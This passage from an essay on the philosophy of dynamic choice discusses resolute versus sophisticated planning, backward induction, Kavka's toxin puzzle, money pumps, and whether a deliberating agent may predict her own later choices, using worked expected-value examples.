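The restriction is reasonable only if she can resolve at will. If she can only try, the chance of failure belongs in the calculation, as Pollock's argument implies. If she agrees and then tries to make the resolution, with a chance s of succeeding, her expected utility is 4s − 6(1 − s) = 10s − 6, so agreeing is better than declining only if s is above 0.6. She does better to try before she answers the student, and to agree only if she succeeds. Provided that she can tell a fixed resolution from a passing enthusiasm, her expected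 utility is then 4s, which is positive for any s above zero.

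## Planning around one's later self, or holding to the plan

Securitists ask what a resolution made today would bring about. Economists and decision theorists who study choice over time also ask what a person should do when the time comes for a later step in her plan and she no longer wants to take it. In their central cases, the reason is a change in her preferences that she can foresee, not laziness or forgetfulness.

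### One tree and three ways of choosing

Nora has an exam tomorrow morning, and a friend has invited her to a party tonight. By her preferences this afternoon, going and leaving at eleven is worth 10, staying at home is worth 6, and going and staying until three is worth 2, because she would then do badly in the exam. But she knows that if she goes, by eleven she would rather stay than leave.

| Chooser | This afternoon | At eleven | Value by this afternoon's preferences |
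|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | goes, planning to leave at eleven | stays | 2 |
| Sophisticated | stays at home | is at home | 6 |
| Resolute | goes, resolved to leave at eleven | leaves | 10 |

Only the resolute chooser keeps to the best plan once her preferences have changed.

The economist Strotz described the other two in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period and can reconsider her plan at any time. Unless she discounts the future at a constant rate, the plan that looks best today will generally not look best later. If she doesn't notice this, she keeps abandoning her plans. Once she notices, she can precommit, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan among those she will follow. Strotz himself precommitted by taking his salary in twelve monthly instalments,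 though he could have taken it in nine and earned interest.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes the later work. In 1976 Peter Hammond showed that only the reversal of preferences matters, whatever causes it. His example has the same structure as Nora's. Someone's first choice is to try an addictive drug and then stop, his second is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. Once he has started, however, he would prefer to continue. Hammond called Strotz's consistent planning "sophisticated". In 1990 Edward McClennen added resolute choice as a full alternative. Strotz had already rejected the idea, saying that it isn't rational to obey a plan just because it was optimal when viewed from an earlier date.

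The table uses Nora's preferences this afternoon. Resolute choice would look worse if we used her preferences at eleven, when she would rank staying until three above leaving. Strotz compared a person over time to a succession of different individuals, and if that is right, it isn't obvious why we should judge by the afternoon's preferences. One reason to do so is that she will have them again tomorrow morning.

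### Backward induction

Sophisticated choosers reason by backward induction, starting from the last choice in the tree. At eleven, Nora would prefer staying at the party to leaving, so she crosses out the branch on which she leaves. Going to the party therefore means staying until three, which is worth 2 by her present preferences. Staying at home is worth 6, so she stays at home. In a longer tree, she would repeat the procedure at each earlier choice, treating the later choices as settled.

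Crossing out a branch amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If p is Nora's credence that she would leave at eleven, the expected utility of going is

10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

The expected value of going is 2 + 8p, where p is Nora's credence that she would hold firm. Backward induction gives the result for p = 0, which is 2. If she were certain to prefer leaving, it would give the result for p = 1, which is 10. Backward induction is therefore the special case of the expected-value view in which the agent is certain of every later choice. If Nora is unsure, she should go when 2 + 8p is greater than 6, which means when p is above 0.5.

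The same formula gives the most she should pay for a way to bind herself, such as a taxi that is sure to take her home at eleven. With the taxi, going is worth 10 minus the taxi's cost. If p is 0.25, she would otherwise stay at home and get 6, so the taxi is worth up to 4. If p is 0.75, she would go anyway and expect 8, so it is worth up to 2. Strotz thought people bind themselves less often than we might expect because they are unsure what they will want and what will happen. If the university announces at ten o'clock that the exam is postponed, Nora will wish she hadn't booked the taxi. A resolution is more flexible, since a resolute chooser may still change her plan when she learns something new.

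Naive choosers can learn to be sophisticated. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, consider gamblers who plan to continue while they are winning and stop once they are losing, but then do the opposite. In their model, the agent observes what she did, expects to do the same next time, and chooses again on that basis. They prove that in a problem with T periods, she reaches the sophisticated strategy after at most T − 1 rounds, so Nora would need only one bad night to reach it. Learning is this quick in the model partly because the agent is certain that she will repeat what she did. If Nora instead starts with a credence of 0.8 that she would leave on time, one failure might reduce it only to 0.7, and she would be right to accept the next invitation.

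A common objection to backward induction concerns choices that a rational person would never reach. If going to the party is irrational, then by eleven Nora would already have acted irrationally, so she would have no reason to expect to choose rationally from then on. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that this objection fails when the recommended choice ends the problem, as staying at home does. Applied to Nora, their argument starts by supposing that going is not irrational. Then she could reach eleven without having made a mistake, so she would still be rational and would act on her preference to stay at the party. She can foresee this now, which makes going worth 2 and staying at home worth 6. Going is therefore irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The argument assumes that she is certain of her future rationality,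 but only as long as she has done nothing irrational. It also assumes that acting rationally at eleven means doing what she then prefers.

### When the later options tie

If Nora would be indifferent at eleven, backward induction doesn't predict what she will do. Either choice would then be rational, so going could lead to 10 or to 2. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a cautious rule on which it is irrational to choose an option that could rationally lead to something worse than any result the alternative could rationally lead to. On this rule Nora should stay at home, since 2 is worse than the 6 she would get there. On the expected-value view, the answer depends on how likely she is to leave when she is indifferent. If she is equally likely to leave or stay on, p is 0.5 and going is worth exactly as much as staying at home. If she is even slightly more likely to leave, she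 should go.

She might also find the two options too different to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) takes an example from John Broome, in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God is neither better nor worse than saving Isaac, nor equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and he may reasonably turn back at the foot of it. But together these choices are worse than never setting out, because by the time he turns back he has damaged his son's trust. A small incentive would break a tie, but it would not settle a choice between options that can't be ranked. If Nora were merely indifferent at eleven, the offer of a lift home would make her leave.

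Abraham would avoid the bad result if he kept to his plan unless he preferred to depart from it. This is a mild form of resolute choice, since it never requires anyone to act against a preference. Gustafsson objects that someone who has no preference for continuing isn't irrational to stop. Even if that is right, continuing isn't irrational either. Someone who knows she habitually keeps to her plans in such cases can be confident she will do so again, so she can start plans that would be too risky without the habit.

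### What a resolution can change

The best case for resolute choice starts from the fact that a resolution can make the later choice depend on the present one. If Nora goes to the party without making a resolution, she will stay until three. If she first resolves to leave at eleven, and she is someone who keeps her resolutions, she will leave then because she resolved to. So by resolving before she decides whether to go, she changes what would happen if she went.

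This is consistent with Lewis's requirement that her choice leave the true dependency hypothesis unchanged, because these hypotheses cover only her going and her staying at home. If resolving counts as one of her present acts, they have to cover it too.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Goes with a resolution | Goes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves only if she has resolved to | 0.6 | 10 | 2 |
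| She stays late regardless | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| She leaves on time regardless | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

With these credences, going with a resolution is worth 7.6 and going without one is worth 2.8, so she should resolve and go.

A sophisticated chooser can accept all of this, and if a resolution would work, she would use it as she would use a taxi. But McClennen also claims that at eleven o'clock it would be rational for Nora to leave, even though she would then prefer to stay. If this claim is false, resolutions of this kind work only on people who will be irrational when the time comes, and someone who expects to remain rational can't rely on one.

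McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier defend the claim by judging ways of deliberating rather than single acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational person follows whatever way of deliberating best serves her concerns. In cases like Nora's, keeping to well-chosen plans leads to 10, while always choosing the act that best serves her concerns at the time leads to 6.

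McClennen also worked out what each kind of chooser has to give up. According to Lotito, the naive chooser gives up consistency between what she plans and what she does. The sophisticated chooser gives up judging a plan the same way whether she settles it all at once or carries it out in stages. If Nora could press a button this afternoon that would take her to the party and bring her home at eleven, she would press it, yet she rejects the same plan when she has to carry it out in stages. The resolute chooser gives up separability, the principle that a person should choose at each point as she would if the rest of the decision tree had never existed. Nora would stay if she found herself at the party at eleven without having planned anything, but as a resolute chooser she goes home because she planned to.

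Separability is less obviously true when a choice involves risk. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose such a person has a 66% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise gets to choose between the certain $2,400 and the gamble. Beforehand she plans to gamble, since that gives her a 33% chance of $2,500 overall. If she reaches the choice, she prefers the certain $2,400, so her preference reverses without any temptation. Someone who maximises expected utility never reverses in this way. The economist Mark Machina argued that she has reason to gamble as planned, because the 66% risk she has already run is, like something she has consumed, still relevant to her. That defence doesn't help Nora, who has run no such risk by eleven.

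### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) introduces a much harder test case. A billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

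Say the million is worth 100 to you and the illness is worth −5. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will leave you 5 worse off in both cases, so by backward induction you won't drink. If you are confident of that tonight, you presumably can't intend to drink, and you get nothing. A person who would drink can form the intention, and ends up with 95. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be worth 100, but nobody who foresees that she won't drink can carry out that plan.

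Gauthier and McClennen conclude that it is rational to drink, provided that you did well to adopt the plan. Many people find this unbelievable, though most agree that a rational person should resist ordinary temptation. The cases differ because Nora already wants, this afternoon, to leave the party at eleven to help her in the exam, whereas you never want to drink the toxin. Even tonight, you would prefer to have the money without drinking, so drinking later would not satisfy any earlier preference. *On the Rationalist* (2009) adds that a reason for drinking has to outweigh your reasons for refraining, and it is hard to see what could do that once the money is in the bank.

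Michael Bratman treats the two cases differently. He thinks that a rational planner has some reason to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that she should also consider how she will see the matter when the plan is over. Nora will regret it in the morning if she stays until three but not if she leaves at eleven, so she should leave. If you drink the toxin, you will spend a day ill for nothing and regret it, so you should not drink. Bratman doesn't treat regret as infallible, since people sometimes regret things they had good reason to do. A drawback of his view is that a rational person who knows what she will do can't get the million.

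Gauthier and McClennen can reply that a theory of rationality shouldn't leave its followers poorer than everyone else. But the billionaire pays for an intention, and paying people for a state of mind can enrich those who reason badly. The encyclopedia mentions a person who superstitiously fears a jinx if she takes the money and doesn't drink. Because of this fear, she can be sure she would drink, so she can intend to and collects the million, but that doesn't show her fear was rational.

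### Acting against one's own preferences

The main objection to resolute choice is that it seems to require Nora either to act against her preferences at eleven or to have changed them. Gustafsson develops this objection while defending money-pump arguments. These arguments are meant to show that certain patterns of preference are irrational because someone who has them would pay for what she could have kept for free.

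In one of these arguments, a woman has a coffee with one lump of sugar. She can't taste a difference of one lump, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. A waiter first offers to leave her alone with her coffee if she pays him a small sum. If she refuses, he offers to exchange it for one with two lumps, and if she refuses that, for one with three. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take three lumps. At the second offer she would therefore take two, which she prefers to three. So at the first offer she is choosing between paying to keep one lump and ending up with two, and if the sum is small enough, she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept the same coffee without paying.

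Foresight doesn't protect her, but resolving to refuse every offer would. Gustafsson asks how she could keep that resolution when the waiter makes his last offer and she prefers three lumps to one. He considers several answers, and each has a counterpart in Nora's case.

Nora might leave at eleven while still preferring to stay. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, because her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about, including the exam. A defender of leaving could say that it serves her ends, since going and leaving is better than never having gone. Gustafsson replies that by then she has already gone, so the alternative to leaving is staying, which she prefers.

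She might instead change her preferences when she resolves, so that at eleven she wants to leave. Gustafsson objects that someone who escapes exploitation by changing her preferences has in effect admitted that something was wrong with them. He adds that the original problem didn't include the option of changing them, and that doing so could make her worse off. These points are effective against someone defending her preferences about sugar, but they matter much less to Nora, who would gladly be rid of the preference she would have at eleven. If changing it makes her worse off by less than 4, going and leaving is still better than staying at home. In his later work Bratman moved towards this answer, suggesting that when rationality requires a person to keep to a plan, it may also put pressure on her to change the preferences that conflict with it.

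Another answer is that Nora can't stay once she has resolved to leave. But most people who make a resolution know they can break it, and if Nora had removed the option of staying, she would have bound herself as Odysseus did.

Finally, she might care about keeping to her plan for its own sake, so that at eleven she would rather leave as planned than break the plan by staying. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this, because merely having decided something earlier gives her no reason to do it now. Treating it as a reason is like honouring a sunk cost. In an online comment about money pumps, Gustafsson similarly says that what an agent could have chosen earlier shouldn't concern her now.

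This last argument is more convincing for the coffee than for the party. When the waiter makes his last offer, the danger of paying for nothing has passed, so the reason for the resolution is gone. At eleven, Nora's exam is still ahead of her. She has the same reason to leave as she had in the afternoon, but gives it less weight. This doesn't yet justify resolute choice, though. If the exam is reason enough to leave, she should leave whether or not she made a plan. If it isn't, the plan has to add something, and Gustafsson finds this addition mysterious. Bratman's appeal to regret is the most promising explanation, because Nora can care at eleven about tomorrow's regret.

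Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much. In their example, someone takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never makes a difference, but if she goes on long enough, she won't finish. She must stop in time, but she needn't have planned when. If Nora's evening is like this, staying five minutes longer is always slightly better, but staying until three is a disaster. She may leave at any of many acceptable times, even though she would prefer to stay a little longer. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that a reasonable long-term goal permits this. They explain why leaving can be rational without a resolution, but Nora still has to judge this afternoon how likely she is to leave in time.

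### A bargain between selves

McClennen described resolute choice as cooperation between a person's present self and her later ones. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, takes up this idea and points out that the earlier self can compromise with the later one rather than simply dictate. Suppose that Nora could also leave at midnight and would value the outcomes as follows.

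| Outcome | Value this afternoon | Value at the party |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 6 | 3 |
| Leaves at eleven | 10 | 5 |
| Leaves at midnight | 8 | 7 |
| Stays until three | 2 | 9 |

The sophisticated chooser stays at home, which is worse by both sets of preferences than leaving at eleven or at midnight. McClennen objects that sophisticated choice gives up such gains.

Jaffray also asks why the selves should cooperate. In game theory, sophisticated choice is recommended for players who can't rely on each other, and Nora's later self has an obvious motive to defect, because her earlier self has already let her go to the party by the time she has to do her part. Jaffray answers that successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. He then looks for the least they would have to agree on. One proposal is that no self may take a step that belongs only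 to dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another would do better whatever happened. This rule is enough to stop money pumps, but Jaffray gives an example in which steps that each pass this test add up to a dominated plan, so the selves need to cooperate more closely.

His selves differ in how they handle uncertainty, but they all prefer more money to less, so they share a standard for ruling out plans. Nora's selves disagree about how good the outcomes are. At the party, she prefers staying until three to any other outcome, and her selves share no standard that rules it out.

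A compromise can still help by making the plan easier to keep. Nora would give up 4 by her preferences at the party if she left at eleven, but only 2 if she left at midnight. Suppose her credence is 0.4 that she would keep a plan to leave at eleven, and 0.8 that she would keep a plan to leave at midnight. If she stays until three whenever she fails, the eleven o'clock plan is worth 2 + 8 × 0.4 = 5.2 and the midnight plan is worth 2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8, so only the midnight plan is better than staying at home.

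Some evidence suggests that people can be resolute. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated*, classified people by how they allocated a sum of money. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and rather few were naive or myopic. Myopic choosers treat each choice as if it were the only one they would ever make. But dividing up money in an experiment involves little of the temptation that Nora would face, and the result doesn't show whether the resolute majority were rational.

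Even if McClennen is right about what Nora should do at eleven, she has to predict this afternoon whether she would do it. A naive chooser and a resolute one both go to the party with the same intention and may feel equally determined, so Nora, like Procrastinate, has to judge by how often she has kept such resolutions. If she kept three of the last ten, going is worth about 4.4, and she should stay at home unless she has reason to think she is more likely to keep tonight's.

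## Whether a deliberating agent may predict her own choices

When Nora estimates how likely she is to leave the party on time, she treats her own free choice as something to forecast. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. Some hold that a person can't have credences about what she will choose while she is still deliberating. Others say that someone who consults her past behavior when she should be making up her mind is avoiding responsibility for what she does.

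### The choice she is making now

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a deliberating agent has no credences about which of her present options she will take. Levi (2007) defends much the same view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. The simplest argument for it is that such credences would be useless. In White's example, someone wondering whether to get up thinks she will probably stay in bed. That is no reason to stay there, and it is no reason to get up either, because if it persuaded her to get up, it would no longer be true.

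Spohn and Levi also argue from betting. Decision theorists often measure a person's credence by the price at which she would as readily buy a bet as sell it. If that price is 45 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.45. This method fails for bets on one's own present choice. With a follow-through probability of 0.25, agreeing to the review is worth −5 to Procrastinate and declining is worth 0. Suppose she can buy a bet on her agreeing that costs 12, in the same units, and pays 18. If she buys it and agrees, she ends up with 6 − 5 = 1, so she should do both. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers the same odds, but the gain of 2 is too small to make agreeing worthwhile, so she should refuse it. Whether she should bet depends on how much she stands to win and not on the odds, so her willingness to bet doesn't reveal a credence.

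Levi's own version uses a bet on the option Procrastinate already prefers. The bet pays 1 if she declines, so she can buy it at any price up to 1, decline, and lose nothing. If her credence that she will decline is the highest price she would pay for the bet, she must be certain that she will decline. Levi also holds that an act is available to a person only if she isn't already certain that she won't do it. Agreeing is therefore not available to Procrastinate, and in general the only available options are those it would be rational to choose. A theory of rational choice would then never rule out anything a person could do. To avoid this result, Levi denies that a person should have credences about her present choice.

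Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that being willing to buy the bet and decline is not the same as being willing to buy the bet. If the price is 1 and she has any doubt that she will decline, she can only lose by buying it. Levi answers that she can't have this doubt while both acts are under her control, and that if she does have it, she isn't deliberating. Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure her credence here, since offering her a bet changes what she is likely to do. But she may still have had a credence before anyone offered her one. This seems right. Levi's position is also milder than his title suggests. He allows that a deliberator could have such credences without being incoherent, but thinks they would be useless to her because she couldn't use them to calculate expected values.

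Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes a case of Andy Egan's in which your credence about your present act affects that act's expected utility. You are aiming a gun at a king. Killing him would be worth 10, missing −10 and holding fire 0. You may have a brain lesion that makes people readier to shoot but also makes them miss. Your credence that you have it is 0.3, so shooting is worth 7 − 3 = 4. But three quarters of the people who shoot have the lesion, so once you are sure that you will shoot, shooting is worth only 2.5 − 7.5 = −5. Joyce concludes that you should not act on an expected utility until it takes account of what you are likely to do. Causal decision theorists disagree about what to do in such cases, but your credence about your present act is clearly relevant. Schwarz's professor is in a similar position,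 since his confidence that he would phone this afternoon rises as he leans towards phoning now.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), adds that a ban on predicting one's own choices while deliberating would make credences come and go for no reason. Suppose you are 50% confident this afternoon that you will order red wine with dinner. Under the ban, you must drop that credence when you begin to consider the wine list, although you have learned nothing that counts against it. Huw Price has suggested that a deliberator has no evidence about her own choice. Hájek replies that a deliberator usually has more evidence than onlookers do, because she knows how she has chosen before and can feel which way she is leaning.

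Hájek also rejects Levi's claim that there would be nothing left for a theory of choice to rule out. A rational person needn't be certain she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet have worked out which option is rational, and until she has, she can regard several as possible. Someone who is certain she will order red is also still able to order white.

### Why later choices are different

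Even if Spohn and Levi are right that an agent may not predict the choice she is now making, Procrastinate may predict whether she would write the review, because today she is deciding only whether to agree. Rabinowicz quotes an earlier work in which Levi says that an agent may have credences about what she will choose at a second stage if she takes a given option at the first. Spohn once considered extending the ban to later choices, but came to agree with Levi.

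The ban does cover some credences about later conduct, because the rules of probability can turn them into credences about the present choice. Recall the person deciding whether to enrol in an evening course. Her credence that she would study is 0.5 if she enrols and 0.3 if she doesn't. If she also has an overall credence of 0.4 that she will study, her credence that she will enrol must be

(0.4 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.5.

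So the ban rules out her overall credence of 0.4. She loses nothing by this, since she shouldn't use that figure anyway.

A deliberating agent would lose a great deal if she could not predict her later choices. Rabinowicz shows this with a two-player game. The first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 9, or pass the move to the second. The second can end the game with nothing for either player or pass the move back, and the first then chooses between 10 each and nothing for either. The first player should obviously pass at the start, but only because he expects to choose 10 each at the end. If he could not predict that choice, he would have no good reason to give up the 9.

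The ban causes more trouble when the present choice is a sign of character. Suppose that Procrastinate's credence that she would write the review if she agreed is 0.25, but that it would rise to 0.4 if she learned that she was going to agree and fall to 0.1 if she learned that she was going to decline. By the same rule, her credence that she will agree must be (0.25 − 0.1)/(0.4 − 0.1) = 0.5. Levi doesn't allow her that credence, so he must also forbid the 0.25, which causal decision theory uses, and leave her with 0.4. He accepts the general point, and argues that the famous cases in which causal and evidential decision theory seem to disagree require credences that a deliberator should not have. So his thesis leaves Procrastinate's follow-through probability unaffected only if her agreeing is not evidence of what she would do next.

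### Epistemic evasion

Berislav Marušić also objects to some predictions about later choices. According to his definition in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), which White quotes, a person commits "epistemic evasion" when something is up to her and she settles whether she will do it by considering evidence of what would happen if she decided to, instead of the reasons for and against doing it. On this view, if Procrastinate looks at her record and concludes that she won't write the review, she treats writing it as if it were not up to her. She should ask whether to write it and, if the answer is yes, decide to write it and expect that she will.

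According to Schwenkler and Bierson, Marušić allows a person to count the difficulty of a task, such as the effort and the lost evenings, as a reason against taking it on. He also allows a gambler who has decided to quit to stay away from casinos because he would probably give in there. The gambler decided whether to gamble by weighing reasons, and uses the prediction only to work out how to carry out that decision. By the same reasoning, Procrastinate could arrange a Friday meeting with the student because she would otherwise put the work off, but she couldn't decline for that reason.

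White replies with the Mother's Day case. The woman thinks that no resolution she makes now will settle how she speaks once she has her mother on the phone. In thinking this, she doesn't deny that she will choose her words or be responsible for them. Her inability to settle such things in advance is a fault, but she would still have it if she ignored the evidence of it.

Marušić also argues that people who rely on predictions give their reasons the wrong weight. It seems irrational to intend firmly to do something one thinks one probably won't do. If Procrastinate lets predictions determine what she may intend, the student's career will count in favour of the review only to the extent that it makes her likely to write it. But the career is just as important even if it wouldn't motivate her at all. White agrees about the career's importance, but denies that someone who uses predictions must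 think otherwise. Even if Procrastinate can't rationally form a firm intention to write the review, its importance can still justify taking the first step and hoping to go on, as it does for Green outside the police station.

Some appeals to one's own unwillingness are plainly bad. David Enoch imagines telling someone that he ought to save a drowning child, and the person replies that he isn't going to. White explains why this is no excuse. What a person has most reason to do now can't depend on what he is now willing to do, since he could change his mind. It may depend on what he will be willing to do later, because he can't make that choice yet.

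Schwenkler and Bierson add an objection that is hard for Marušić to answer. Suppose you are offered a well-paid job as a firefighter, where people will die if you aren't brave. You know that you are much less brave than the person who would get the job if you declined. A friend advising the fire service would mention your cowardice. It would be strange if you alone had to ignore it, on the grounds that it is up to you whether to be brave.

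### Being certain and still having to decide

The idea that prediction and decision exclude each other often rests on the assumption that a person has two standpoints, one for observing herself and one for acting, and can't occupy both at once. Hieronymi thinks this picture is misleading and instead distinguishes two questions. A tennis player answers the question whether she will lose a match by looking at evidence, such as her opponent's record, and the question whether to lose it on purpose by considering what she would gain. Evidence that she will lose, however strong, is not a decision to lose, but she can have answers to both questions at once.

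Hieronymi's happy cases are meant to show that you can be certain what you will choose and still have a decision to make. Suppose your closest friend tells you that you will adopt a child, and you believe it because your friend knows you well. You haven't decided yet. The decision is momentous, and you don't yet see the reasons for it as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you don't need to set aside your belief in the prediction. If anything, you become more convinced that your friend was right about you. Hieronymi bases your certainty on a friend's word because an opponent could otherwise say that it came from a decision you had already made.

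An opponent might also object that nobody can deliberate without regarding the future as open. Hieronymi answers that it has to be open only in the sense that it depends on what you decide. If you have a 30% chance of developing a fatal genetic illness and can do nothing about it, the outcome is uncertain, but you have nothing to decide. With the adoption, the outcome is certain but depends entirely on your decision.

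The adoption case counts against Levi's claim that an option is unavailable to someone who is certain she won't take it. You could still refuse to adopt the child, and it would be a mistake to stop deliberating because you were sure you wouldn't refuse. Levi could say that your certainty played no part in your decision. That is true here, but it doesn't show that you can't have the certainty.

Certainty about a later choice can also be a reason for acting now. Someone might agree to testify against her employer partly because she is sure she won't back down in court, and nobody would accuse her of evading responsibility. Hieronymi concludes that if evidence of steadfastness may count in favour of starting, evidence of weakness can't be objectionable simply because it is used to predict one's own decisions. Procrastinate's fault is ordinary weakness of will: she can't count on herself to do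 what she thinks best. Her best response is to find a way to write the review. If there isn't one, she should decline, because agreeing in defiance of the prediction would be irresponsible.

### The Mother's Day call and Pierre

White accepts all these uses of self-prediction but thinks there is a limit. The woman who would be cruel to her mother on the phone should email her instead. Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret, seems to reason the same way. He is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. Both settle for second best because they expect to fail at the best option, but only the email seems sensible. The betrayal would be no better if Pierre told the secret to cheer somebody up, so his selfishness doesn't explain the difference.

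White explains the difference by asking what makes the second-best course better than the worst one. The email is better than a cruel call because it spares the mother's feelings, which a kind call would also do. Telling the secret now is better than telling it later only because it makes Pierre popular, which he would have to give up if he were loyal. White calls a reason "ideally defeated" if it favours the second-best course over both the best and the worst. Under his anti-opportunism constraint, such reasons can't help to justify taking the second-best course, so people may limit the damage their faults will do but may not use those faults as an opportunity for gain.

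White's constraint can change which option she should choose. On the earlier figures (10 for a kind call, 6 for an email and −10 for a cruel call), she should call if her chance of staying kind is above 0.8. Suppose that 1 of the email's 6 points comes from the time she saves by not calling. That reason is ideally defeated, so under the constraint she should value the email at 5, and the threshold falls to 0.75. If her chance of staying kind is 0.78, she should call, although she would send the email if she could count the time saved.

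Suppose Pierre values betrayal at −20 whenever it happens, popularity at 3 and lasting loyalty at 0. If he keeps quiet tonight, he has a 0.05 chance of staying loyal for good. Keeping quiet is worth 0.95 × −20 = −19, and telling now is worth −20 + 3 = −17, so he maximises expected value by telling. If he may not count the popularity, telling is worth −20, so he should keep quiet as long as he has any chance of staying loyal.

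White's constraint allows Pierre to tell the secret now if he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do twice the damage. Keeping quiet now is then worth 0.95 × −40 = −38, while telling is worth −20 even without the popularity. He may tell it because he would be doing so to protect his friend's reputation, which loyalty would also protect. Hieronymi agrees that Pierre isn't evading anything in this case, but would put the constraint a little differently. In her version, someone looking for the next-best plan should rely only on reasons she would want to act on if she could count on herself.

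### Reasons and logoi

Schwenkler and Bierson agree that Pierre should keep quiet but not about why. They use Anscombe's distinction between a reason and a *logos*. A reason, in her sense, is something good or bad that an act would bring about or prevent, and that we can recognise as good or bad independently of the act. For example, a reason not to move a box might be that the shelf would fall down. A *logos* is anything that excludes reasons as a promise does, such as a rule or a right. If we try to say what is wrong with breaking a promise as such, we end up saying that it breaks a promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's contrast between a fine and a fee illustrates the difference. A factory that dumps chemicals in a river may have to pay $1,000 either way, but if the payment is a fine, the law also forbids the dumping.

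Predicting that you will fail later can undermine some reasons for acting now, but not others. If you are refusing a snack in order to eat less, but you know that refusing it will make you so hungry that you later buy something worse from a vending machine, you might as well have the snack. But if you are refusing it to keep a religious fast, you shouldn't break the fast now just because you will probably break it later. According to Schwenkler and Bierson, Pierre's mistake is to treat his friend's trust like the diet, as a reason that a prediction of failure can undermine.

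They test this against a variant of Pierre's case. A friend tells Leanne a harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it until the end of the evening. Leanne thinks she will probably fail, and she could tell it now in a way that would improve her standing. If the improvement is worth $5 to her and she has a 0.1 chance of lasting the evening, the expected value of telling now is −15 and that of keeping quiet for now is 2 − 18 = −16. It seems fine for her to tell. But the improvement in her standing is ideally defeated, so under White's constraint she should not count it. The main difference between Leanne and Pierre is that nobody is relying on Leanne's loyalty.

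Another of Schwenkler and Bierson's cases is even more damaging. A billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if you train for a marathon and finish it, but to register you have to miss your child's piano recital. Say that finishing would be worth 30 overall, going to the recital 5, and registering but not finishing 0. If your chance of finishing is 0.1, registering is worth 3 and you should go to the recital. But finishing also requires missing the recital, so under White's constraint the recital can't count in favour of declining, and you would have to register even if your chance of finishing were one in a thousand.

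Their explanation also covers cases where someone else is expected to fail. Suppose Pierre is discreet, but his sister knows the secret and is going to tell everyone next week. He still must not tell it tonight for a laugh. A constraint on exploiting one's own faults doesn't cover this case, but the friend's trust rules out telling the secret in both versions.

The weak point of the account is that it doesn't determine which reasons a given *logos* excludes. Schwenkler and Bierson accept that a promise may be broken in the face of serious danger, and that someone may take bread without paying to save a life, but they judge such cases one at a time. It isn't obvious what they should say about the case where Pierre breaks a confidence now to prevent himself from betraying it more harmfully later. By their reasoning, he may do so only if he may also break it to stop another person from causing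 the same harm. They also think that people can give themselves *logoi*. Someone who has resolved never to smoke again shouldn't buy good cigarettes in case he lapses when he meets an old smoking friend. If he had merely calculated that each cigarette does more harm than good, buying them could make sense. He may find it hard to tell whether he has made a resolution or only a calculation.

### What goes into the calculation

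Levi's thesis doesn't restrict the probability an agent gives to following through in cases like these, provided that the present choice isn't evidence of the later one. The other accounts do restrict what an expected-utility maximiser can use. The table applies them to Pierre and to the Mother's Day call. In the Mother's Day case, the caller has a 0.78 chance of staying kind, and 1 of the email's 6 points comes from the time saved.

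| Account | Pierre tells now | Pierre keeps quiet | She emails | She calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −17 | −19 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Marušić | −17 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| White | −20 | −19 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Schwenkler and Bierson | excluded | −19 | 6 | 5.6 |

In Marušić's row, keeping the secret and staying kind are assumed to be wholly up to Pierre and the woman, so each should decide to do it and ignore the chance of failure. His advice matches White's in both cases, but if the woman's chance of staying kind were below 0.75, White could recommend the email and Marušić could not. Schwenkler and Bierson let the woman use the whole calculation because she has promised nothing, but they rule out one of Pierre's options before he calculates.

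Some apparent counterexamples to maximizing expected value simply miscalculate it. White describes Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps an almost full packet because she will probably relapse, and keeping it would then save her $10. The anti-opportunism constraint doesn't rule this out, since saving money doesn't conflict with giving up for good. But having cigarettes in the house makes a relapse more likely. If giving up is worth $10,000 to her, she should throw the packet away as long as that raises her chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points. White suspects that her attitude is also at fault, but isn't sure that a further constraint is needed.

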